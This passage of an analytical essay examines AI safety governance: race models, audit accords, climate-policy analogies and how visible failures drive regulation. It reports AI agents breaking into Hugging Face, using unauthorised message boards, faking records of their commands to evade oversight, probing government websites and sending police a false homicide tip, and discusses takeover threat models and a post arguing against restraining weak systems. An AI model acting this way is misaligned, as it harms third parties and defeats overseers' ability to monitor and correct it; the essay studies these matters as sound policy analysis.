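
- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
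- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

None of the accord's four steps changes the number of companies, the discount rate, the prize or the advantage of a head start, which determine how fast a racing company goes. Companies therefore still accept a month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percent, and Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, but in the model a law with the same contents wouldn't slow the race either.

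The audits could still make AI safer by getting companies to do more safety work. If they raised every company's safety share to 25 percent, the risk would fall to 54 percent, as calculated above. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to about 4 percent.

Gan's model doesn't cover how well the controls work. An auditor who persuaded a board to hold back a dangerous AI model would slow that company down, but Gan's model leaves this out. It also doesn't let one company respond to what another's auditor finds. That response sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's game, so outside evaluators could help slow the race if rivals learned what the evaluators found. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

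Gan finds that companies would slow to the pace a common rule would set if each published its capability research immediately, because none could then get ahead. Publishing would also give the research to foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, firms need to know only how capable a rival's AI is, which an evaluator could report without revealing how the rival built it.

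## How visible failures create demand for governance

The White House Accord came roughly two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and might not exist without that break-in. Visible AI failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, which leads to safety spending and rules. Safety research that prevents visible failures could therefore weaken the demand for governance. Such research could also replace work that companies or governments would have paid for anyway.

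### The commercial and political equilibria

A forum post from September 2026 makes this argument using two equilibria, levels of safety effort that the world tends to return to after a disturbance. In the commercial equilibrium, AI companies profit from some safety work because it protects their brands and prevents harm that would bring lawsuits or regulation, so they spend on it until another dollar would earn more in capability research.

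In an invented example, a company is willing to spend $100 million on stopping its agents from taking harmful actions. A charity publishes $10 million worth of the same work. The company now needs to spend only $90 million, so total safety spending stays at $100 million and the company can use the other $10 million to race faster. The post treats the extra racing as a minor effect because safety budgets are small, but on this argument the charity has added almost no safety.

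The other equilibrium is political and works like a thermostat. Warning signs make people more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety, including regulation. That effort reduces the warning signs, so awareness falls, and then effort does too. Effort settles at a level that looks adequate given the warnings people see, but the actual danger may be much larger, for example if AI systems only pretend to be safe.

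Suppose that AI would produce 100 warning signs a year if nobody did anything, that each unit of safety effort prevents one, and that society supplies k units of effort for every warning sign that remains. Effort then settles at 100k/(1 + k), and x units of outside work raise the total by only x/(1 + k). These numbers are also invented:

| Effort per warning sign (k) | Society's effort | Remaining warning signs | Total effort if outsiders add 10 units |
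|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 82 |
| 9 | 90 | 10 | 91 |

When k, the strength of society's response to warnings, is 4, society cuts its own effort by eight units in response to ten units of outside work. Raising k from 1 to 4 adds 30 units, which supports the post's recommendation to fund advocacy that makes governments respond more strongly to each warning.

The post exempts work that doesn't change how many failures people see and that companies have little reason to pay for. Its examples include ambitious alignment research, which might become useful only with much more capable systems, and methods for verifying a treaty. It also defends taking safety jobs at AI companies, because people who care about catastrophe are less likely to fix problems superficially in ways that produce deceptive systems.

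Nobody has measured k. The post acknowledges that the response can be late and uneven, and outside work remains useful during the delay. If dangerous systems arrive before governments react, that work may provide most of the protection.

### When preventing failures could do harm

The post also claims that some safety work could be slightly harmful. At first, AI systems are too weak to take over the world even if unrestrained, so people survive a failure and can learn from it. Later, systems could take over unless developers restrain and monitor them. Eventually no restraint is enough, and a badly aligned system takes over without warning.

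Someone who expects alignment to be inadequate may hope for a large early failure that frightens governments into a treaty. Restraining weak systems too well would prevent that failure. The post therefore suggests that companies shouldn't adopt the restraints yet, although its author is unsure how long they take to set up. It argues that skipping a safety measure would do little harm because it might only cause a small early failure, which would then lead to work that prevents a large one.

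The argument holds only if failures lead to good rules while people are still paying attention, and if the early failures are harmless. The months after July 2026 provide a first test of the argument.

### What followed the July break-in

Companies responded with measures such as OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's delay of its next model. By mid-October ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had started a global hiring drive for AI safety, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. But some staff were leaving. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon said on 8 September he was resigning from Anthropic because it and OpenAI were more focused on beating competitors than on safety. None of the leading companies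 seems to have published how much its safety spending rose, so the size of the commercial response is unknown.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill probably wouldn't have applied to it.

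Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI on 9 September and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Around the same time, OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. The request may be sincere, but a company that has just had to spend more on safety also gains if its rivals must do the same.

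House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By then, Congress's chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The break-in can't have started this inquiry, which was under way before OpenAI disclosed the incident, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, but over young users' safety and mental health.

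The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August and sent out information requests later that month. By 11 October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said a formal investigation was also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

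The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it generally exempts testing done before a model reaches the market. A Commission official argued that the act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

Congress had passed no law in response by early December, although members kept introducing bills. One from 10 November would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that lawmakers hadn't agreed on which ideas belonged in a final law or whether it should override state laws.

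One visible failure led to a binding rule within a year. Early in 2026 Grok, xAI's chatbot, created nude images of people without their consent, and Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* traces an EU ban on such tools to the resulting outrage. The ban has applied since 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The victims were identifiable and the rule was narrow. The same set of amendments also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

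Officials acted fastest where a law already gave them powers. The Commission and the FTC could demand documents within months of the break-in, while members of Congress had to start with bills. This suggests that a failure is more useful when earlier governance has already given somebody the authority to follow up on it.

### Whether attention lasts

Public interest hadn't faded by November. In one exit poll from the midterm elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question doesn't separate fear of AI from anger about data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting them. Members of both parties then launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November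 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

New incidents helped keep the subject in the news. In October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. If attention depends on new failures, it will fade as companies fix them, as the thermostat argument predicts. Four or five months is too short to tell whether attention depends on them.

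### Accidents and laws in other fields

Accidents in other industries have often led to laws, but many of those laws were already in draft. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress passed a bill, stalled since 1933, that required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe.

A rule passed after an accident may also have little to do with what went wrong. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required manufacturers to prove that drugs worked, even though the problem with thalidomide was that it was unsafe. Senator Estes Kefauver, who sponsored the law, had already spent years investigating drug companies over their prices.

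Larger accidents don't reliably lead to stronger laws. The Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and by August 1990 Congress had passed a law phasing out single-hulled tankers. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers and released far more oil, but Congress passed no comparable law on drilling safety. The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that disasters change policy most where organised groups are ready to use them. This supports the forum post's advice to fund advocacy before the next failure.

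Famous cases can mislead because people forget the accidents that changed nothing. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin avoided this problem by studying how US state legislatures acted after mass shootings. In the year after a shooting, legislators in that state introduced about 15 percent more firearms bills. The number of new laws tightening gun restrictions didn't rise measurably. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions rose by at least 75 percent.

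With AI, too, the same failure could support opposite rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on audits and incident reporting, would originally have barred states from adding their own requirements in those areas. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the bill's Democratic sponsor proposed letting stricter state laws stand, Broadband Breakfast reported.

### Whether small failures are harmless

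Small failures already have victims, including Hugging Face, and people can also draw the wrong lesson from them. Before the Challenger disaster, shuttles had returned from earlier flights with damaged O-rings, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, two months before they attacked Hugging Face, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Hawley accuses the company of knowing that agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. METR, a research organisation that examined the incident, didn't determine when OpenAI found out. If Hawley is right, this early warning had little effect on the people best placed to act on it.

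A failure also has to be visible to serve as a warning. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully faked a record of their commands, though METR described the faking as small in scale. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press. More capable systems may hide failures better, so the number of visible failures could fall while the danger rises.

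### Hearing about a technical fix

People might also lose interest in regulation if they hear that researchers have found a solution. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI, but climate researchers have tested something similar with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. Some researchers worry that people who hear about geoengineering will become less willing to cut emissions, a form of moral hazard.

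Most of the experiments find little or no such effect:

- Fairbrother (2016), in *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, surveyed a nationally representative British sample. A short introduction to solar geoengineering didn't change most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy.
- Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked Americans about a proposed national carbon tax. Those who had read about geoengineering were significantly more likely to support it.
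- Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, studied 2,284 Americans and measured donations to climate charities and clicks on petitions as well as stated opinions. They found no significant effect, and a separate test for whether any effect was negligible supported the same conclusion.
- *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement*, a working paper by Christine Merk and Gernot Wagner, reports an experiment with about 340,000 Facebook users. Messages about geoengineering mostly made people neither more nor less likely to support an environmental group.
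- Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, found that balanced information didn't lower Americans' average support for cutting emissions.

These results don't rule out small effects. If Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo divided their sample equally between the geoengineering text and two comparison texts, the difference between two groups in the share supporting a tax would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The study could then miss a shift of 3 points, which could decide a close vote.

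How people hear about the fix also matters. In an American experiment by the psychologist Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues, describing geoengineering as a major solution made people worry less about climate change and support emission cuts less, but describing it as a small part of the answer did not. Advertisements that call an AI company's models safe are closer to the first description, while most safety papers are closer to the second.

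The climate experiments test the effect of reading about a fix. The forum post's argument is about what happens when failures stop, and a short survey text can't reproduce the experience of living with a fix that works.

### Leaving a known danger in place

The forum post's reasoning implies that a researcher who knows how to stop agents from escaping might do more good by waiting. Choosing another project is defensible, since nobody has a duty to fund every safety method, and a charity that funds treaty verification instead of containment deceives no one. But a developer that leaves a known hole open exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and it may have to pay for the damage. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests carry out hacks, The News International reported.

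Waiting for an accident could also backfire. Legislators act on warnings from people they trust, and if it came out that safety researchers had allowed an accident to happen, opponents of regulation could dismiss everything those researchers said afterwards.

A developer can instead fix the flaw and publish what went wrong, as OpenAI did in its August report on the break-in. This may frighten people less than a disaster would, but it spares the victims and doesn't require guessing when AI systems will be able to take over. Mandatory incident reporting would make such disclosures routine, so that safety work could reduce harm without hiding the evidence of danger. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents within 15 days, but it exempts structured testing, which leaves out many failures that developers could catch before anyone gets hurt.

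## Why climate economics recommends both research subsidies and a carbon price

Climate policy also combines research with rules, and economists have studied how the two interact there for far longer than anyone has in AI. They usually recommend using both a carbon price and subsidies for research into clean technology. A carbon price charges polluters for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, through a tax or by making them buy permits. In this comparison, the carbon price corresponds to governance and the subsidies correspond to technical research.

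### Two market failures

*A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) gives two separate reasons why companies neglect clean technology. The first is that pollution is an externality. A factory owner pays for steel and workers but not for the damage the smoke does, and so has little interest in technology that would reduce that damage.

Knowledge has the opposite problem. A company that invents something pays the whole cost, but rivals learn from the invention and customers pay less than it is worth to them. Patents let the company capture only part of this benefit. Economists call the rest a knowledge spillover, and it leads companies to do too little research of every kind. Both problems affect clean technology.

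Companies can also do too much research, since some of an inventor's profit comes from taking customers away from rivals. Jaffe and colleagues note this effect but say that, on the evidence, spillovers outweigh it. They also describe problems that slow the spread of a finished technology. Early users show everyone else whether it works and get nothing for doing so. A landlord who chooses a building's insulation often doesn't pay its heating bills, and so has less reason to install good insulation.

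An invented example shows why one policy can't correct both failures. Dirty electricity costs 5 cents a unit to produce and causes 4 cents of damage. Clean electricity costs 10 cents, and a $60 million research project would bring that down to 7. The new cost would be 2 cents below dirty electricity's full cost of 9 cents, so on 5 billion units the project would save society $100 million before the cost of the research. Rivals would copy the invention, so the inventor would collect only $50 million of that.

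| Policy | Research | Electricity people buy | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not done | Dirty | 0 |
| Carbon price of 4 cents | Not done | Dirty | 0 |
| Subsidy for the full research cost | Done | Dirty | −$60 million |
| Carbon price and a $15 million subsidy | Done | Clean | $40 million |

With only a carbon price, the inventor would spend $60 million to earn $50 million. With only a subsidy, the new technology would be invented but nobody would buy it, because clean electricity costs 7 cents and dirty electricity costs 5. Manufacturers shelved their early CFC substitutes for much the same reason. Measured in money, the two policies are complements in this example, because the research loses $60 million without a carbon price and gains $40 million with one.

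A high enough carbon price could replace the research subsidy. At about 4.4 cents, the inventor could charge enough to cover the cost of the research. But until the new technology was ready, people would pay 9.4 cents for electricity whose full cost was 9, and would give up some uses worth more than that full cost. The argument for a research subsidy is that it avoids this waste.

### Scientists who choose a sector

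*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) presents the best-known model of how the two policies interact. In the model, an economy makes its output from a clean input, such as renewable energy, and a dirty one, such as fossil fuels. It combines them using the constant-elasticity function described earlier, with equal weights and elasticity ε.

Workers produce each input with machines. Scientists improve the machines, and each period every scientist chooses which sector to work in. A successful scientist improves a machine by a fixed percentage and earns the profits from it for one period. Producing the dirty input harms the environment, which partly recovers by itself. If environmental quality falls to zero, it stays there, which Acemoglu and colleagues call an environmental disaster.

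Scientists go where they expect to earn more. The ratio of expected profits is

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

- Π is the profit a scientist expects from working in a sector (c for clean, d for dirty).
- η is the chance that the research succeeds.
- p is the price of the input.
- L is the number of workers in the sector.
- A is the average quality of its machines.
- α is the share of income spent on machines, about one third.

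Better machines attract scientists because each improvement builds on what is already there. Higher prices attract them to the backward sector, whose product is scarcer. More workers mean more customers for a new machine. The model's equations imply that the price and quality terms almost cancel out, so scientists follow the workers. If research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, the ratio is roughly

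Πc/Πd ≈ (Ac/Ad)^((1−α)(ε−1))

If the economy uses four units of the dirty input for each clean unit and ε is 3, the model implies that dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones and that clean research pays only 40 percent as much as dirty research. Every scientist therefore works on dirty machines, which widens the gap and makes dirty research even more attractive. Production of the dirty input grows without limit, and the economy ends in disaster unless the government intervenes.

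### How long intervention has to last

A government can subsidise profits from clean research at a rate q and tax the dirty input at a rate τ. Together they multiply the profit ratio by (1 + q)(1 + τ)^ε. In the example, they have to multiply it by about 2.5 to move the scientists, and several combinations are enough:

| Tax on the dirty input | Subsidy on clean research profits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 152% |
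| 10% | 89% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 36% | 0 |

Once the scientists have moved, only clean machines improve. When clean machines overtake dirty ones, clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy, so the government can end it. In the example, this takes about 35 years if technology improves by 2 percent a year. If ε were 10, it would take only about 10 years, because the two inputs would be such close substitutes that dirty machines would need to be only 23 percent better to explain why people use four times as much of the dirty input.

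Whether a temporary policy is enough to prevent disaster also depends on the elasticity:

| Elasticity between inputs | What prevents disaster |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | An end to economic growth |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | Permanent intervention |
| Above 1.5 | Temporary intervention, if the environment is still in good enough condition |

When the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs is between 1 and 1.5, better clean machines make the economy richer, and a richer economy buys more of everything, including the dirty input. Production of the dirty input therefore keeps growing even though nobody is improving the machines that make it. The upper limit is 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when α is one third. Acemoglu and colleagues associate permanent intervention with the economist Nicholas Stern and the end of growth with Greenpeace.

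These results are for clean technology that replaces dirty technology. In another version of the model, scientists either make machines more productive or make the same machines pollute less. The economy never stops using the polluting machines, and research on reducing pollution has to keep up with it, so the subsidy has to be permanent and slows long-run growth. The best policy still combines the subsidy with a carbon tax.

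### Why the best policy uses both

The last row of the subsidy table shows that a tax alone could move the scientists. But it would have to be 36 percent however little damage current emissions did, and it would fall on an economy that still depended on the dirty input. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy uses the tax for current emissions and the subsidy for the direction of research. (It also corrects for the high prices that machine makers charge, which has nothing to do with pollution.)

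In their calibrated example, with an elasticity of 10 and a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year, a government that couldn't subsidise research would have to start with a carbon tax 40 times higher than one that could.

Inventors of both clean and fossil-fuel technology ignore the value of what others will build on their work, so this alone doesn't justify favouring clean research. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, explain that the case for favouring it rests on the future size of each market. If the economy is going to move away from fossil fuels, a better gas plant brings most of its benefit soon, and its inventor is paid for much of it, whereas a better solar panel brings most of its benefit decades later, through the panels that improve on it.

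### The calibrated results

Acemoglu and colleagues matched the model to world energy use from 2002 to 2006 and defined a disaster as 6°C of warming. They tried two elasticities, 3 and 10, and two discount rates, 0.1 percent a year (Stern's) and 1.5 percent (the economist William Nordhaus's). A lower discount rate gives more weight to people in the future.

With an elasticity of 10, all research should switch to clean technology immediately. Clean inputs make up 90 percent of the total within 30 years, and the temperature returns to its pre-industrial level after about 90. With an elasticity of 3 and the low discount rate, research still switches immediately, but clean inputs take more than 100 years to reach 90 percent. At the high discount rate, research switches only after about 50 years. The temperature then rises for about 300 years and comes fairly close to the disaster level.

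The next table shows what a worse policy costs, as a permanent percentage cut in consumption compared with the best policy.

| Elasticity | Discount rate | 10-year delay | 30-year delay | Carbon tax without a research subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 8.50% | 16.49% | 1.02% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.69% | 0.79% | 1.66% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.30% | 5.52% | 1.92% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.04% | 0.20% | 3.15% |

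Delay is costly because emissions continue and dirty technology improves in the meantime, leaving clean technology further to catch up. It costs most when clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes, since the economy will soon abandon the dirty machines that scientists improved during the delay. In the bottom row, a 10-year delay costs almost nothing, probably because the best policy wouldn't have switched research to clean technology for 50 years anyway.

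Acemoglu and colleagues say that using a carbon tax without a research subsidy typically costs less than delaying action, but in their figures this holds only at the low discount rate. At Nordhaus's higher rate, relying on the tax alone is worse than waiting 30 years to act.

So a lot depends on the elasticity, which Acemoglu and colleagues didn't estimate. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite two studies that put it between 2 and 3 for clean and dirty energy, and two that found more than 3 in electricity production. All four estimates are above 1.5, so temporary intervention could work, but for energy as a whole the slow transition looks more realistic than the fast one. The model's assumption about how quickly carbon leaves the atmosphere is also optimistic, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, so a real carbon tax would have to last longer.

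### Estimates for electricity and cars

Fischer and Newell (2008), in *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, compared six policies in a model of the US electricity industry. The model covers five years in which companies can invest in better renewable energy, followed by 20 years in which they use it. They assumed that inventors capture half of the benefit of their research, based on studies that found the return to society to be about twice the private return.

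Fischer and Newell set each policy at the level needed to cut total emissions by 4.8 percent. For a carbon price, that level is $7 a tonne. Costs here are the combined loss to consumers, producers and taxpayers.

| Policy | Cost (carbon price = 1) | Emissions in the first five years | Effect on consumers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | 1.00 | −4.2% | −$15.5 billion |
| Limit on average emissions per unit of electricity | 1.41 | −3.9% | +$6.2 billion |
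| Tax on electricity from fossil fuels | 1.61 | −3.7% | −$27.6 billion |
| Minimum share of renewables | 2.04 | −2.9% | +$2.1 billion |
| Subsidy for renewable electricity | 2.47 | −2.9% | +$6.4 billion |
| Subsidy for renewables research | 12.49 | −0.4% | +$5.0 billion |

The research subsidy costs more than 12 times as much as the carbon price because it does almost nothing until the new technology is ready. To make up for the delay, the government has to pay 88 percent of the cost of renewables research, and research spending rises to about 41 times its usual level. A research subsidy also gives nobody a reason to save electricity or to burn gas instead of coal. The cheaper renewables mostly displace gas, the cleaner of the two fuels, so gas generation falls by 19 percent and coal generation by only 4 percent.

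Fischer and Newell found that the best combination of policies, a carbon price with subsidies for research and for learning through production, achieves the same emissions cut as any single policy at a significantly lower cost. Most of the cut still comes from the carbon price.

The ranking applies to modest cuts and to gradual improvements in existing technology. Fischer and Newell expect research policy to matter more when deep cuts require a breakthrough. Their figures are therefore a limited guide to eliminating emissions altogether.

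Acemoglu, Akcigit, Hanley and Kerr (2016) fitted a model to data on energy companies and their patents. According to Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, it differs from the 2012 model in two ways that make the transition to clean technology easier. Fossil fuels become scarcer and more expensive, and occasional radical inventions let clean technology build on the best existing technology, even if it is dirty. In the model, clean research therefore takes over even without a policy, but too late to avoid large climate damage. The best policy is again to switch rapidly, using large subsidies for clean research and a carbon tax.

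*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues) studies car industry patents in 80 countries over several decades. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, patented more clean technology, such as electric and hybrid cars, and less combustion-engine technology. Companies also tended to stay with technologies they had worked on before and to follow what others around them were inventing. Both findings fit the 2012 model, in which research responds to prices and past research attracts more of the same.

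Dechezleprêtre and Hémous call the evidence that energy and carbon prices redirect research unambiguous. The evidence for adding a research subsidy is less direct. It consists of studies showing that research benefits others and simulations like those above, which assume that it does.

### Models that rely more on the carbon price

Some economists think a carbon price is nearly enough by itself. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) studied energy saving, where the inputs are energy on one side and labour and capital on the other. They put the short-run elasticity of substitution close to 0, meaning that the two sides can hardly replace each other. When energy becomes scarce, its price rises so much that scientists turn to saving it, as they did after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Research moves towards whichever side is lagging, so neither stays behind. In this model the market divides research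 as well as a government would, so no research subsidy is necessary.

This result is consistent with the 2012 model because the two answer different questions. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous conclude that carbon pricing can be the main policy for promoting technology that saves energy, but that moving from fossil fuels to clean energy takes more government support.

Other objections concern the size of the spillovers:

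- Hart (2019) used a model in which knowledge passes between sectors. Clean research can then learn from dirty research, so it needs less help to catch up. The best policy still includes research subsidies, but they matter less.
- Greaker and Heggedal found that research subsidies are less effective than carbon taxes if patents last a long time, according to *Induced Effect of Environmental Regulation on Green Innovation*. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous reply that even a permanent patent doesn't pay an inventor for improvements that others make later.
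- If inventors create entirely new products and don't build on each other's work, permanent patents can remove the need for a subsidy.

Carbon prices also redirect research, which makes them more effective than older models predicted. Fried (2018) calculated that the tax needed to cut emissions by 30 percent in 20 years is 19.2 percent smaller when research can change direction.

Adding more policies can do harm. Under a fixed cap on emissions, for example, a subsidy that gets one company to build wind farms frees permits for another company to pollute. *Environmental and technology policy options in the electricity sector* notes earlier findings that overlapping policies make emissions markets less efficient unless they correct another market failure. It also argues that if people underestimate the value of saving energy, the price of electricity should reflect its full social cost, so subsidies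 that lower the price are less desirable.

### Models that rely more on subsidies

A carbon price doesn't always encourage the right research. In a model by Gans (2012), a tighter cap on emissions reduces the use of fossil fuels, so companies have less reason to use them more efficiently. According to *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020), Gans also finds that a tighter cap may not increase research into alternative energy, though it probably increases research into removing pollution.

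Subsidies also have an advantage when only some countries act. If one group of countries taxes carbon, part of the polluting industry moves elsewhere, and research there may turn towards dirty technology to serve it. Hémous (2016) found that subsidising clean technology within those industries can instead make the subsidising countries better at producing the goods cleanly, so that they win back production. If knowledge spreads far enough, researchers in other countries start working on clean technology too.

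The American shale gas boom shows how a cheaper but still polluting technology can draw research away from clean energy. Acemoglu, Aghion, Barrage and Hémous (2021) found that the boom cut emissions at first, because power companies replaced coal with gas. But the ratio of green to fossil fuel patents in electricity has fallen substantially since 2011, two years after the boom began. In their model, the boom eventually makes emissions higher than they would have been without it, and the best response is larger subsidies for clean research.

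Progress on a technical fix can backfire in a similar way. In a model by Acemoglu and Rafey (2019), better geoengineering leads companies to expect lower carbon taxes, so they do less clean research now and emissions can rise. This happens because the government can't commit to keeping the tax, and it doesn't depend on voters losing interest, which the survey experiments tested.

### The political argument for subsidies first

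Fischer and Newell's figures also show why politicians might prefer a research subsidy, even though it is the most expensive policy for society. The carbon price is the cheapest, but it costs consumers $15.5 billion a year, mostly through higher electricity bills. The government could give back the $16.4 billion it collects, but voters would have to trust it to do so. The research subsidy makes consumers $5 billion better off by making electricity cheaper, and taxpayers pay for it less visibly.

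Governments may also struggle to convince companies that the carbon price will be high. They could promise a high price to encourage research now, but once research had made clean energy cheap, they would no longer need the price to be so high, and companies can foresee this. Some opponents of carbon pricing concluded that research should come first. Fischer and Newell reply that a much lower carbon price is enough when combined with research subsidies, and that a lower price is easier to promise. If even a lower price is politically impossible, they add, subsidising research alone isn't the next best choice.

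Robert Stavins, who helped develop the two market failures argument, addressed the political case in a 2010 essay on Grist, an environmental news site. Three American think tanks had proposed spending up to $25 billion a year on energy innovation, and he thought their report wrongly presented this as a substitute for carbon pricing. He accepted that the proposal might win support from both parties because it promised benefits without sacrifice, and he thought many of its ideas were worthwhile alongside a carbon price.

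But Stavins doubted that it would be much easier to pass. Congress hadn't come close to funding about $4 billion in requests for an existing energy research agency. The report also proposed new taxes, including a very small carbon price, so that the spending wouldn't add to the national debt.

The 2012 model partly supports the subsidies-first position. If the elasticity is above 1.5 and the environment is in good enough condition, a temporary research subsidy can prevent disaster without a carbon tax. Emissions would be higher in the meantime, and successive governments would have to keep the subsidy until clean technology overtook dirty technology, which takes about 35 years in the example with an elasticity of 3. If a government ended the subsidy after 10 years, scientists would go back to improving dirty machines, and dirty technology's lead would start to grow again.

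## How far the climate result applies to AI

Both market failures behind the two climate policies have counterparts in AI. Catastrophic risk is like pollution, because most of the harm falls on other people, and safety methods are like clean inventions, because rivals can copy them.

### Why companies may do too little safety research

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that safety research has two features that usually lead companies to invest too little. Its results are mostly algorithms and ideas, which spread to competitors more easily than machines or buildings do. Its costs also come early and don't depend on sales, so when more companies share the market, each has fewer customers to spread them over.

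Suppose a safety method would cost $300 million to develop and would save each of five developers $100 million in accident costs. Together they would save $500 million, but none would pay for the method alone. An insurer that covered all five would have a reason to pay, because it would get most of the savings through lower claims.

Trout therefore proposes a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through one mutual insurer, which the developers would own. The law would in effect push them into a joint research venture. Trout expects such an insurer to support tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for controlling models that developers don't trust. It wouldn't fund speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on the products it insured, so public research grants would still be essential. (Trout works for the Artificial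 Intelligence Underwriting Company, which didn't fund the paper.)

Nobody appears to have measured how large the shortfall in safety research is. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research given higher priority, but the survey measures opinion. Energy economists have better evidence from the studies of returns to research that Fischer and Newell relied on.

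### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several competing businesses that build on it, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency pays for the mistake through lost reputation or a fine. The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
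2. The provider negotiates an access fee with each business separately.
3. Each business decides how much safety training to add.
4. The businesses compete for customers.

The provider gains from safety even though it doesn't pay for accidents, because businesses will pay more for a safer model. Its safety training helps every business, but suits each one less well than training on that business's own data. Each business has a target level of safety and makes up any shortfall the provider leaves.

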